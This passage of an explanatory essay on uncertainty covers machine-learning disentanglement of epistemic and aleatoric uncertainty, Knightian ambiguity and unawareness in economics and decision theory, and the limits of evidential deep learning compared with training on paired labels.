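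Some correlation is unavoidable. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate the unavoidable part at 0.45 or less, by comparing the disagreement between human labellers with the models' epistemic estimates. That limit could be too low, because errors in either measure would make the correlation look weaker than it is, but the errors would have to be large to make a correlation of 0.99 look like 0.45.

They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary uncertainty of a single network and the Mahalanobis estimate, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. This suggests that two purpose-built estimators may separate the two kinds of uncertainty better than one formula does. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports a related success on five benchmarks.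 Training one set of parameters on reducible prediction error and a separate set on label ambiguity substantially lowered the correlation without hurting accuracy.

High correlations also occur outside image classification. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation reached 0.91 for one model.

De Jong and colleagues varied one kind of uncertainty at a time and found that much of the trouble was in the aleatoric estimate. With the entropy decomposition, the epistemic estimates of deep ensembles followed the change in training-set size with a correlation above 0.95. The aleatoric estimates should not have responded, but across the methods they had a correlation of about 0.6 with the change in epistemic uncertainty. In an ensemble trained on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate was again well-behaved, but the aleatoric estimate responded to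 both kinds of uncertainty.

Even the direction of the error varies between studies. On CIFAR-10, aleatoric estimates rose as the training set grew in de Jong and colleagues' experiments but fell in Wimmer and colleagues'. Training time may partly explain the difference, because de Jong and colleagues made more passes through the smaller training sets, which gives a network more opportunity to memorize labels and become overconfident.

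In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, compared uncertainty estimates with known true values. They took the inputs from 13 real data tables and generated the outcomes from a known distribution over functions, with known noise. For any training sample, they could then work out which functions were still plausible and how much those functions disagreed about a new input. They tested 17 methods on 312 tasks.

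The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread of plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Most methods' estimates of the two had correlations between 0.33 and 0.57, although one method based on decision trees reached 1.00. By this comparison, the entanglement is much less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. But the new tasks involved predicting numbers from tables, so the results do not show that the earlier figures for image classifiers were wrong.

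Getting the correlation right is also not enough to estimate epistemic uncertainty well. In these tests, the methods' epistemic estimates had rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.69 with the true values, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimates. The main target for epistemic uncertainty included the predictor's own error as well as the spread of plausible functions, and all the methods tracked the spread alone better than the two combined. For instance, an underfitted model can be wrong everywhere while its candidate predictions agree closely, so a measure of their disagreement misses the error.

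### Judging ignorance by proxy

Outside such artificial data, nobody can observe a network's true epistemic uncertainty. A second doctor's label for a scan is evidence of how much labels vary by chance, but no label shows which functions remain plausible given the training set. Researchers therefore judge epistemic estimates by how well they perform on some other task.

One common check is whether the estimate falls as the training set grows. An estimator whose output automatically falls with the number of examples would pass this check, but it would be wrong on Young's hidden bit, where the true value stays at 0.693 however much data arrives at *X* = 0.

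Another check is whether a model makes fewer mistakes when it declines to answer its most uncertain cases. But a model errs because of chance as well as ignorance. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, 2026) proves that the best uncertainty score for this task is a weighted mix of true aleatoric and true epistemic uncertainty, so a perfect measure of ignorance alone may not be the best score. The methods in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark also performed about equally on this task, and few beat an ordinary network.

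Active learning tests whether an uncertainty estimate picks useful examples to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues' results show that an estimate can do this well and still be a poor guide to how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove.

The most popular proxy is detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. This equates unfamiliarity with ignorance, but a network may classify a strange-looking cat correctly and with good reason, or be ignorant about an input that looks familiar. Success can also depend on how the inputs differ from the training data. In the 2024 benchmark, the Mahalanobis method was the best at detecting corrupted photographs, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

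Wizgall and colleagues tested this proxy by training models on chemical measurements of white wines and checking whether the epistemic estimates were higher for red wines than for unseen white ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen red wine gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen white one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Red wines lie far from white wines in these measurements, and simple distance scored 0.98. The two methods that had best matched the known true uncertainty scored almost the same.

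They then selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. The same two methods dropped to 0.53 and 0.55, while an ensemble of neural networks that had been less accurate on the true values came first with 0.67. A classifier trained to distinguish the two colours still scored 0.95, so the reds were recognizable. Changing the selection of wines thus changed which method looked best at estimating ignorance.

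Some researchers combine several proxies. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) pairs aleatoric estimates with disagreement between annotators and total uncertainty with calibration, and measures entanglement by whether the theoretically appropriate estimate beats the alternative on each task. This can show that two estimates are interchangeable in practice. But if the appropriate estimate loses, the estimate may be poor, or the task may not depend on that kind of uncertainty. Paplhám finds, in theory and in experiments, that out-of-distribution detection, active learning and directly measuring avoidable error favour different methods, and asks researchers to say which decision their estimate is meant to support.

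## Knightian uncertainty: unknown probabilities and unlisted outcomes

The mutual-information term needs a list of candidate probabilities and a weight for each one. In Young's example, the predictor knows that a fair coin set the hidden bit, so each value gets a weight of 1/2. A predictor who has no idea how the bit got its value has no sound basis for those weights, and one who has overlooked a candidate can't give it any weight. People now use "Knightian uncertainty" for both situations, although Frank Knight had a somewhat different problem in mind.

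### Knight on dice, fires and factories

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) asked why firms make profits when competition should push prices down to costs. Hazards with known frequencies can't be the explanation, because firms can treat them as costs. A champagne maker loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, and includes the loss in the price as it does wages. Although the owner of a single building can't budget for fire this way, an insurer that covers thousands of buildings can. Knight concluded that profit must come from hazards that nobody can average over many cases.

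Knight sorts probabilities by how people arrive at them. An *a priori* probability comes from calculation. The chance of rolling a six with a perfect die is one in six, and nobody needs to throw the die to check. A *statistical* probability comes from counting similar cases, as when an insurer works out how many buildings of a certain type burn down each year. People make an *estimate* when they have no group of similar cases to count. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can do some calculations, but the situation is too unusual for past results to show how likely those calculations are to be wrong. In the following chapter, Knight calls measurable uncertainty "risk" and keeps the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

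Knight did not think that the boundary was sharp. No two buildings are exactly alike, so even fire statistics depend on a loose idea of similarity, and almost every decision can be compared with some others. The manufacturer could look up how often factory extensions succeed, although Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on that figure. The manufacturer could also check how often their own judgement was right across past decisions of every sort. Knight believed that many decisions rest on this kind of reasoning, and that firms choose managers by it. It is one of the few methods that still work for an event without precedent, because it uses the forecaster's track record instead of data on similar events. But that record is a good guide only if the forecaster's judgement is about as reliable on unprecedented events as on ordinary ones.

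Knight also insists that people in business do form probabilities. The manufacturer estimates one, then separately judges how far to trust it, but neither number is based on an objective probability.

Economists have therefore read Knight in different ways. LeRoy and Singell argued in 1987 that he allowed people to have subjective probabilities for everything, and that by "uncertainty" he meant hazards that no market will insure, for instance because insured people would become careless. Langlois and Coşgel replied in 1993 that his real subject was classification, and that the entrepreneur's job is to judge which kinds of case are possible. The passage about the manufacturer's own probability supports LeRoy and Singell, while the definition of an estimate supports Langlois and Coşgel because it depends on there being no valid way to group cases. The usual textbook reading, in which Knightian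 uncertainty means that people have no probabilities, fits the chapter less well than either.

### Keynes on what cannot be calculated

John Maynard Keynes argued in his *Treatise on Probability*, also from 1921, that some probabilities have no numerical value. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) says that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. For other matters, he sees no scientific basis for calculating a probability and writes that "we simply do not know." His examples are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time, the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete, and the social position of wealthy people in 1970.

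People still have to act, and Keynes observes that they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume that the present will continue, trust that market prices already reflect the future, or copy the majority. These conventions rest on so little knowledge that they can collapse without warning. Keynes does not take investors' behavior as evidence that they know anything about the probabilities.

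Dow (2019) writes in *Risk and uncertainty* that Keynes regarded quantifiable risk as the special case and uncertainty as the normal one. For Keynes, uncertainty was still a matter of degree, because people could have better or worse grounds for a belief, depending partly on the weight of the arguments for it.

Keynes's examples include two kinds of uncertainty, which he does not distinguish. Anyone in 1937 could list the possible answers to the questions about war and copper, since a war either comes or does not and a price is a number. But something nobody had imagined yet might make an invention obsolete. In *Knightian Uncertainty*, the cosmologist Jaffe (2017) separates these two situations and considers the second much more severe. The copper price is a case of *ambiguity*, and the unimagined successor to an invention is a case of *unawareness*.

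### Ambiguity: Ellsberg's urn

The standard example of ambiguity comes from Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball at random, and each of the bets below pays $100 or nothing. The probability of black, *p*, could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning | Lowest possible value |
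|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | black | *p* | 0 |
| C | red or yellow | 1 − *p* | 1/3 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. If they are choosing the bet with the better chance of winning, preferring A to B means that *p* is below 1/3. Preferring D to C means that 1 − *p* is below 2/3, so *p* is above 1/3. No value of *p* fits both choices. How much they value $100 makes no difference, because every bet has the same prize. A minority prefer B to A and C to D, and their choices don't fit any value of *p* either.

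The choices conflict with a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. C is A with a $100 prize added for yellow, and D is B with the same prize added. Since C and D pay the same on yellow, yellow should not affect the choice between them. Somebody who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

Ellsberg put the choices to colleagues and seminar audiences as hypothetical questions and gave them time to reconsider, because he was not looking for careless mistakes. Some of the leading theorists followed Savage's rule. Others broke it, felt guilty and thought again. A third group, which included Savage himself, understood that their preferences conflicted with the rule and kept them anyway. Laboratory experiments over the next two decades regularly found the same pattern.

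It's less clear that people dislike ambiguity as such. Fox and Tversky reported in 1995 that the aversion largely disappears when people judge an ambiguous bet without comparing it to one with known odds. Knight considered a similar urn, in which a man knows only that the balls are red and black. He concluded that anyone forced to bet on it would have to treat the colours as equally likely, but most of Ellsberg's respondents did not.

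### Maxmin expected utility

In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave a rule that permits the common choices. The decision-maker keeps a credal set, calculates the expected utility of each action under every distribution in it, and picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. For the urn, the set contains every value of *p* from 0 to 2/3. If utility is proportional to money, the lowest expected values are $33 for A, $0 for B, $33 for C and $67 for D, so the rule selects A over B and D over C. Both choices are possible because the worst case for B is an urn with no black balls, while the worst case for C is an urn with no yellow ones.

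Like Savage's theory, the rule can be derived from axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the requirement that mixing two options with the same third option must never change their ranking, applying it only when the third option is a sure payoff. They also assume that a coin toss between two equally attractive bets is never worse than either bet. This makes sense in the urn example, where a bet on black wins with unknown probability *p* and a bet on yellow wins with unknown probability 2/3 − *p*. If a fair coin decides which bet to take, the probability of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

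Howard Raiffa, one of the theorists whom Ellsberg questioned, used coin tosses to argue for Savage's side. A bettor who can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to pick a colour seems to have no reason to avoid the urn. This argument is fair when the bettor may choose the colour, but Ellsberg deliberately ruled that out. People facing most real hazards don't have such a choice either. For example, a homeowner can't toss a coin to decide whether to be harmed by a flood or by the absence of one.

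A more serious problem is that maxmin can be absurdly cautious. With the full range of values for *p*, it ranks a $1 prize on red, worth 33 cents, above a $100 prize on black, worth nothing in the worst case. Ellsberg's own rule is less cautious because it takes a weighted average of the value under a best estimate and the value in the worst case. If the best estimate is *p* = 1/3 and that estimate gets a quarter of the weight, the $100 bet on black is worth $8.33, so a bet on red is better only if its prize is more than $25. The rule still produces the common choices, with C worth $42 and D worth $67.

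This is equivalent to applying maxmin to a narrower range, from 1/12 to 7/12. Maxmin's degree of caution therefore depends on the width of the set, which the theory doesn't determine. Someone who can't justify a single probability may find it just as hard to justify 1/12 as the lower limit. The same problem arises with neural networks that compute credal sets.

### Unawareness: the wheel before its invention

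Everybody knows that the ball drawn from the urn will be red, black or yellow, but sometimes the possible outcomes can't be listed in advance. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the British economists John Kay and Mervyn King give the invention of the wheel as an example. Nobody could have assigned it a probability beforehand, because doing so would have required the idea of a wheel, and somebody who can describe a wheel has more or less invented it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre told a similar story in 1981 and credited the idea to Karl Popper.

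A set of probabilities does not help with an unlisted outcome. Each distribution in Ellsberg's set assigns all the probability to red, black and yellow, so a blue ball has probability 0 under every one of them. Adding an outcome called "something else" covers the blue ball, but maxmin also requires a payoff for each action in that case. If "something else" could be arbitrarily bad for every action, every action has the same unlimited worst case and maxmin does not distinguish between them.

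People can also be unaware of possible causes rather than possible outcomes. "Will doctors be able to cure Alzheimer's disease in 70 years?" has only two possible answers, but a list of possible routes to a cure made today may leave out the one that works. This kind of unawareness is easier to handle than unawareness of outcomes, because a probability for "yes" has a clear meaning and people will eventually be able to check the answer.

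### The argument from betting

Many statisticians and economists deny that any uncertainty is unmeasurable. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage developed their main argument, that anyone's willingness to bet reveals a probability. Ellsberg presents this case fairly before attacking it. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had imagined the cricket captains of England and Australia throwing a die to decide who bats first, with Australia batting first only on a one. Shackle held that the only meaningful answer to "who will bat first?" is that we do not know. Ellsberg points out that most people would bet on England and offer good odds. They may also bet on events for which there are no statistics. If their bets are consistent enough, an observer can work out a numerical probability for each event, including those whose uncertainty Knight called unmeasurable.

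In Savage's version, "consistent enough" means that a person can rank all the available actions, obeys the sure-thing principle, and chooses the same event to bet on whatever the size of the prize. Given these and a few more technical conditions, the person acts as though maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution.

The theorem is correct, but Ellsberg's respondents don't meet its conditions. A defender can reply that they ought to, since Savage offered his postulates as standards of rational choice, not as descriptions of how people choose. But Savage's own test for such a standard was whether people want to follow it once they have thought it through, so the respondents who still violated the postulates after reflection are a problem for him.

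A person can also have a betting rate without a good reason for it. Someone pressed to bet on the geoengineering question will eventually name a price, much as survey respondents say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. The price accurately measures their attitude, but the precedents that would justify it are still missing. This is why Knight and Keynes could accept that people form such numbers and still insist on the distinction between risk and uncertainty.

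De Finetti's sure-loss argument is meant to show that someone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a person will buy or sell two tickets at 40 cents each, one that pays $1 if an event happens and one that pays $1 if it does not. A bookmaker can buy both for 80 cents and collect $1 either way. If the price is 60 cents each, the bookmaker can sell both for $1.20 and pay out only $1. The person avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to $1, as the probabilities do. Prices that break the other rules of probability allow a certain loss through similar combinations of bets.

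The argument needs several premises:

- The person names one price per ticket, and will either buy or sell at it.
- If they would accept each of several bets alone, they accept all of them together.
- Within the range of the stakes, each dollar is worth the same to them.
- The possible outcomes are known, and someone can settle every ticket.

A person facing ambiguity can reject the first premise by paying at most 40 cents for either ticket and demanding at least 60 cents to sell one. The bookmaker then can't guarantee a profit, because selling the person both tickets brings in 80 cents and costs $1, while buying both costs $1.20 and returns $1. Ellsberg showed in his doctoral thesis that someone who uses intervals of probability can avoid a sure loss. The person passes up some bets that a Bayesian with a probability of 50% would take, such as a ticket at 45 cents. Whether this is a mistake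 depends on whether the 50% is well founded, which the argument alone can't establish.

Maxmin has a related problem when information arrives in stages. Suppose someone has chosen bet D, which pays $100 on black or yellow, over bet C, which pays $100 on red or yellow. They then hear that the ball is not yellow. D is now a bet on black, with a worst-case value of $0, while a bet on red has a worst-case value of $33, since the urn holds 30 red balls and at most 60 black ones. The person would therefore pay $10 to exchange D for a bet on red. Since they make the exchange only if the ball is not yellow, they receive $100 on yellow, gain $90 on red and lose $10 on black. C would have been $10 better unless the ball was yellow, when the two pay the same. Someone who foresees the exchange can avoid this by choosing C at the outset, or by resolving to keep D despite its new worst case. But each remedy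 requires overriding a preference that maxmin recommends, so this objection is harder to escape than the original sure-loss argument.

None of these arguments applies to unawareness. Before anyone had thought of the wheel, no bookmaker could have sold a ticket on it, so the last premise fails and there is no betting rate to measure.

Milton Friedman, who had studied at Chicago when Knight taught there, rejected Knight's distinction outright. In his textbook *Price Theory*, he sided with Savage and argued that economists may treat people as if they assigned a number to "every conceivable event". Friedman generally judged theories by their predictions, so he would not have worried that nobody consciously calculates these numbers. But Ellsberg's result is about behaviour, and people who choose A and D do not act as if they had assigned any probability to black. Friedman's claim also covers only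 "conceivable" events, which excludes those nobody has yet thought of, such as the invention of the wheel before anyone had the idea.

### Soares's defence of a single framework

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a different case against the category in a series of online posts. He argues that "Knightian uncertainty" is a name for several limitations of a reasoner with finite time and memory, and that ordinary probability can handle all of them, though he does not deny that people find some questions harder than others.

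One limitation is a failure of introspection, when people can't turn a vague feeling into a precise number. Soares would say that a tyrannosaur skeleton is between 66 and 67 million years old, but not in which minute the animal was born. If the survival of the world depended on naming the minute by which there was a 50% chance that the animal had been born, he would still try to pick the best one. The other limitation is a failure of prediction, when the right hypothesis never comes to mind. Soares's example is the Alzheimer's cure. Somebody who gives it a 50% chance can ask whether the typical surprise of the next 70 years would make a cure more or less likely, and adjust the number accordingly. If they can't tell which, they can stay at 50% while expecting their estimate to change a lot.

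The reply to the first part is that an agent can act without relying on a single probability. Maxmin also always selects an action, and Soares grants that it treats Knightian uncertainty differently. His argument therefore succeeds only for people who already accept that they should maximize expected utility.

His treatment of surprises is more helpful. It fits how good forecasters reason, and it works well for yes-or-no questions where past surprises offer some guidance. It also requires the predictor to reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which is difficult because, as Jaffe points out, Bayes' theorem needs a specified probability distribution. To learn from evidence, a reasoner has to say how probable that evidence would be if the unlisted hypothesis were true.

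Suppose a doctor gives one disease a probability of 60%, another 30%, and "something else" the remaining 10%. A test then gives a result that occurs in 2% of patients with the first disease and 1% of patients with the second. If the result occurs in 0.1% of patients with "something else", the probability of "something else" falls from 10% to 0.7%. If it occurs in half of them, the probability rises to 77%. An experienced doctor may know how often such results have had an unexpected cause, and can choose a sensible figure. Without that experience, the doctor has to guess the figure, and the updated probability just reflects the guess.

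Soares could answer that a guess is still the best anyone can do. That may be true for choosing an action, but it doesn't follow that the guess belongs in the same category as an insurer's fire statistics. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, an online post about discussions of AI, agrees with Soares that the label "Knightian uncertainty" wrongly suggests something irreducible. It keeps the label anyway, because it covers much of what prevents "rationalists", an online community that favours Bayesian reasoning, from communicating well with other people about AI.

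### Is Knightian uncertainty just epistemic uncertainty?

Some machine-learning papers, such as *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, use "Knightian" and "epistemic" as synonyms. This is plausible for ambiguity, because someone who is unsure about the mix of black and yellow balls in the urn could resolve the uncertainty by counting them. Researchers who represent ignorance by the width of a credal set have a further reason to merge the terms, because the same interval represents both.

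Even so, ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty are not the same. The coin from the box with known contents involves epistemic uncertainty but no ambiguity. Ambiguity is better described as epistemic uncertainty for which there are no well-founded weights. Keynes might have rejected even that description because, as Dow explains, he traced uncertainty to the "organic nature of the subject matter". If the price of copper in 1957 was not yet settled in 1937, no information available in 1937 could have removed the uncertainty about it.

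Knightian and epistemic uncertainty are not the same in cases of unawareness. Someone who has never thought of a wheel has no opinion about whether anyone will invent one, so they are not unsure about it. They are ignorant in a loose sense, and a description of a wheel would remove that ignorance, but it would also create epistemic uncertainty, which further information could then reduce. *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the two, as part of a wider argument about how learning systems cope with novelty.

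The usual measures of epistemic uncertainty also miss unlisted outcomes. Suppose a predictor assumes that an urn contains only black and yellow balls and initially considers every mix equally likely. It then sees 1,000 draws with replacement, 500 of each colour. The mutual-information term for the next draw is now about 0.0005, so almost no epistemic uncertainty seems to remain. But if one ball in 10,000 were blue, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no blue ball in 1,000 draws. The term would be the same after these draws with or without blue balls in the urn, because the calculation includes only black and yellow.

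## Why prediction loss does not teach a single network its own ignorance

Training several networks, or putting a distribution over the weights, gives a second-order distribution but takes extra computation. Training one network to output that distribution directly would take less. Log loss can teach a network the role of chance from single labels, but a similar loss does not teach it the extent of its own ignorance.

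### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed the best-known method of this kind, *evidential deep learning*, in 2018. An evidential classifier outputs a positive number for each class instead of the usual probability. These numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard type of distribution over probabilities. The predicted probability of a class is its number divided by the total. A larger total makes the distribution narrower, so researchers interpret the total as the amount of evidence.

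With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) give the flat distribution that describes an untossed coin. Each head adds 1 to the first number and each tail adds 1 to the second, so 50 heads and 50 tails give (51, 51), a much narrower distribution. Ideally, a network would output large numbers where it has learned a lot and small ones elsewhere. But the network isn't given such counts, so it has to learn the numbers by lowering a loss.

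Amini and colleagues extended the idea to numerical outcomes in 2020. Their network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over possible means and variances. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by dividing the expected noise variance by one of the four numbers, which acts as a sample size. Young criticizes this formula for its built-in shrinkage.

### One label cannot reward a spread

Suppose one network assigns all its probability to a coin having a 0.5 chance of heads, while another assigns half to a 0.1 chance and half to a 0.9 chance. The coin lands heads once. We can score the networks with log loss in two obvious ways.

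One way to score the networks is to average each one's candidate probabilities and compute the loss of the result. Both averages are 0.5, so both networks get −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The other way is to compute the loss for each candidate and average the losses. The certain network still gets 0.693, but the split network gets (−ln 0.1 − ln 0.9)/2 = 1.204. Tails would give the same figures. Spread among the candidates therefore has no effect on the loss under the first method but raises it under the second.

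*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that a network gets a higher loss for spreading its weight over several possible probabilities when its score is the average loss across them. This holds for log loss, squared error and any other convex loss. The paper sets two modest requirements, that reported uncertainty should tend to fall as data accumulate and that with unlimited data the network should become certain of the true probability. Averaging the loss fails the first requirement because the loss is always lowest when all the weight is on the observed frequency, however few observations there are. For example, after a single coin toss that lands heads, the network with the lowest loss is certain that the coin always lands heads.

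Evidential methods try to prevent this with a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution, multiplied by a constant λ that the designer chooses. The penalty looks like a Bayesian prior, and for a single toss scored by log loss with λ = 1, it gives exactly the Bayesian answer. But the penalty applies again at every training example, so its influence never fades as the data grows. Solving the formula in Bengs and colleagues for a coin under log loss shows that the network's confidence matches that of somebody who has seen 1/λ tosses. With λ = 0.01, that means 100 tosses, whether the network was trained on ten or ten million.

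Combining the penalty with the other scoring method is no better. If half of a million coin tosses land heads, the flat distribution has the right average and incurs no penalty, so it gets the lowest possible loss. The network then outputs a distribution that represents complete ignorance about the coin, even after training on a million tosses.

Bengs and colleagues prove that the penalized loss fails when λ is very small and when it is too large. They admit that their bounds are rough and may leave a gap between the two, and that a loss not yet proposed might work. Their simulation is weaker support than the proofs, which don't depend on it. For a fair coin at λ = 1, the entropy of the fitted distribution fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, as it should if a learner represents its uncertainty correctly. The entropy is also nearly the same whenever the ratio of λ to the number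 of tosses is the same (8.19 for λ = 1 with 100 tosses, and for λ = 10 with 1,000). This suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole data set, as Bayesian updating does, and not once per toss as in the formula.

### What evidential networks do learn

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) drew 100 new training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions varied. They used this variation as a standard for evidential networks. An evidential network trained on one of these sets should report about the same spread. The standard is reasonable, but it depends on the choice of network and training algorithm, and they do not call it the true epistemic uncertainty.

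The task was to learn a probability that varied smoothly with a single input. When the loss averaged the scores without a penalty, the network's 95% band shrank almost to a line, and the evidence totals were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. When the loss scored only the average prediction, 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples gave widely different totals, because different totals could give the same loss. A penalty made training more stable, but the bands still differed substantially from the standard at every value of λ tested. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget", which λ fixes for the whole training set.

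Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, emphasize the opposite problem, that the learned epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. This fits the coin example, where λ = 0 gives false certainty and any fixed λ above 0 gives a spread that never goes away.

Evidential networks nevertheless detect out-of-distribution inputs well. That task only requires higher scores for strange inputs than for familiar ones, on any scale. Shen and colleagues conclude that the methods are better understood as out-of-distribution detectors, and that they succeed despite measuring uncertainty poorly. Jürgens and colleagues similarly suspect that the scores reflect how densely the training data cover a region, but say that this needs more research. An evidential network may pass the separation test for some pairs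 of inputs, but it fails the tracking test because the amount of uncertainty it reports depends on λ.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, also hold that evidential estimates are meaningful only relative to each other. They claim more broadly that no method that outputs second-order distributions can include its own systematic error in its epistemic estimate, because it has no access to the true probabilities. That is right for a network that gets one label per input, unless it makes assumptions about the data, but it no longer holds when the network gets a second label for each input.

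### Two labels for the same input

Return to the two networks, and suppose the same coin is tossed twice. The network that is certain of 0.5 gives two heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The split network gives it (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41, because two heads are likely if the coin favours heads. The full predictions are:

| Outcome of two tosses | Certain of 0.5 | Split between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
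| Two heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Two tails | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Log loss on the ordered pair is now lower for whichever network is right. If the coins are a mixture of the two biased kinds, the split prediction has an average loss of 1.165 and the certain one 1.386. If every coin is fair, the certain prediction still averages 1.386, but the split one averages 1.650. The variance of the split belief can also be calculated from its predictions. It is the probability of two heads minus the square of the probability of heads on a single toss, which is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

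Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Their network predicts one label for an input, then is shown that label and predicts a second one for the same input. The title refers to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. After seeing one head, the split network raises its probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.82, while the certain network's prediction doesn't change. Multiplying the increase of 0.32 by the original 0.5 gives the variance of 0.16 again.

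If the network is calibrated on pairs, this variance equals its average squared error against the true probabilities. So among all the inputs to which the network gives 50% with a reported variance of 0.0005, at least 95% have a true probability between 40% and 60%. This guarantee applies to the group, so the true probability for any particular input may still fall outside that range.

Real networks are rarely calibrated perfectly, but for yes-or-no labels, a correction works even when calibration is imperfect. It takes held-out inputs with two labels each and multiplies the network's error on one label by its error on the other. Suppose the network predicts a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.9. The two labels agree 82% of the time, which gives a product of 0.25, and disagree 18% of the time, which gives −0.25. The average is 0.16, the square of the network's error of 0.4.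 With only one label, the squared error is 0.25 whatever the true probability is. Paired labels can therefore be used to measure, on average, the systematic error that Jiménez and colleagues consider out of reach.

### How well paired training works

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels per image. They trained it on random pairs of those labels, and trained the other methods on the same labels as separate examples. They then compared the variance each method reported with its squared error, measured against the share of labels each class received. A harder version of the task added classes and scrambled the middle of each image.

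| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Paired labels, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task while its estimated variance stayed the same. The best paired version also used a modified network design, but without pairs that design gave an estimate of only 0.005 when the actual value was 0.052, so the improvement came from the pairs. This test favours the method because the score measures the same quantity that the network learns from pairs. On the small data set, the method sometimes produced negative variances, which are impossible, until Johnson and colleagues added a penalty against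 them.

Osband and colleagues introduced the epinet in their work on epistemic neural networks, which evaluates networks by their joint predictions for several labels. An epinet takes a random number as an extra input. Keeping that number fixed across several predictions makes them depend on each other, as ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias do. But the variation comes largely from a fixed, randomly initialized part of the network, not from labels that reveal how much the network doesn't know. Joint prediction is therefore a good way to express ignorance, but something else must determine how much to express, and in this test the epinet expressed too little.

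Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to make varied true statements about the digits of π. They scored each statement by a ratio, the probability the model gave it before seeing it as a first answer divided by the probability it gave afterward. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit, and its ratio for the statement that this digit is even was 0.53, close to the one-half chance of being right. Across many statements, the share that were false was usually a little below 1 minus the ratio, as the theory predicts for a calibrated model. The ratio should never exceed 1, but it occasionally reached about 10,000 when the first statement was garbled.

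In a third test, a network imitated experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the network's input included its location only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair had the patch in the same place, so the second showed how much the experts' route depended on information the network lacked. When the location was missing, the network kept to paths around the lake, even though its training data contained no accidents.

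### More than two labels

Two labels are enough to determine the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not the whole distribution. For example, one belief about a coin's probability of heads might be split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, while another puts 32% on 0, 36% on 0.5 and 32% on 1. Both give two heads a probability of 0.41, but the average entropy is 0.325 nats under the first and 0.250 under the second, so two labels can't determine which value is the correct aleatoric uncertainty. Three labels can't either, but four can, because the probability of four heads is 0.328 under the first belief and 0.343 under the second.

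Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels. They call a network *higher-order calibrated* if its second-order distribution matches the mix of true probabilities among all inputs that get the same output. For example, if half the scans a network scores at 50% are clear-cut positives and half are clear-cut negatives, its second-order distribution should put half its weight on a probability of 0 and half on a probability of 1. When a network is calibrated in this way, its aleatoric estimate equals the group's average true aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual-information term measures how much the true distributions in the group differ from their average. The proof requires no assumptions about the data or the model class, which is an advantage over Bayesian guarantees that usually require the truth to be among the hypotheses.

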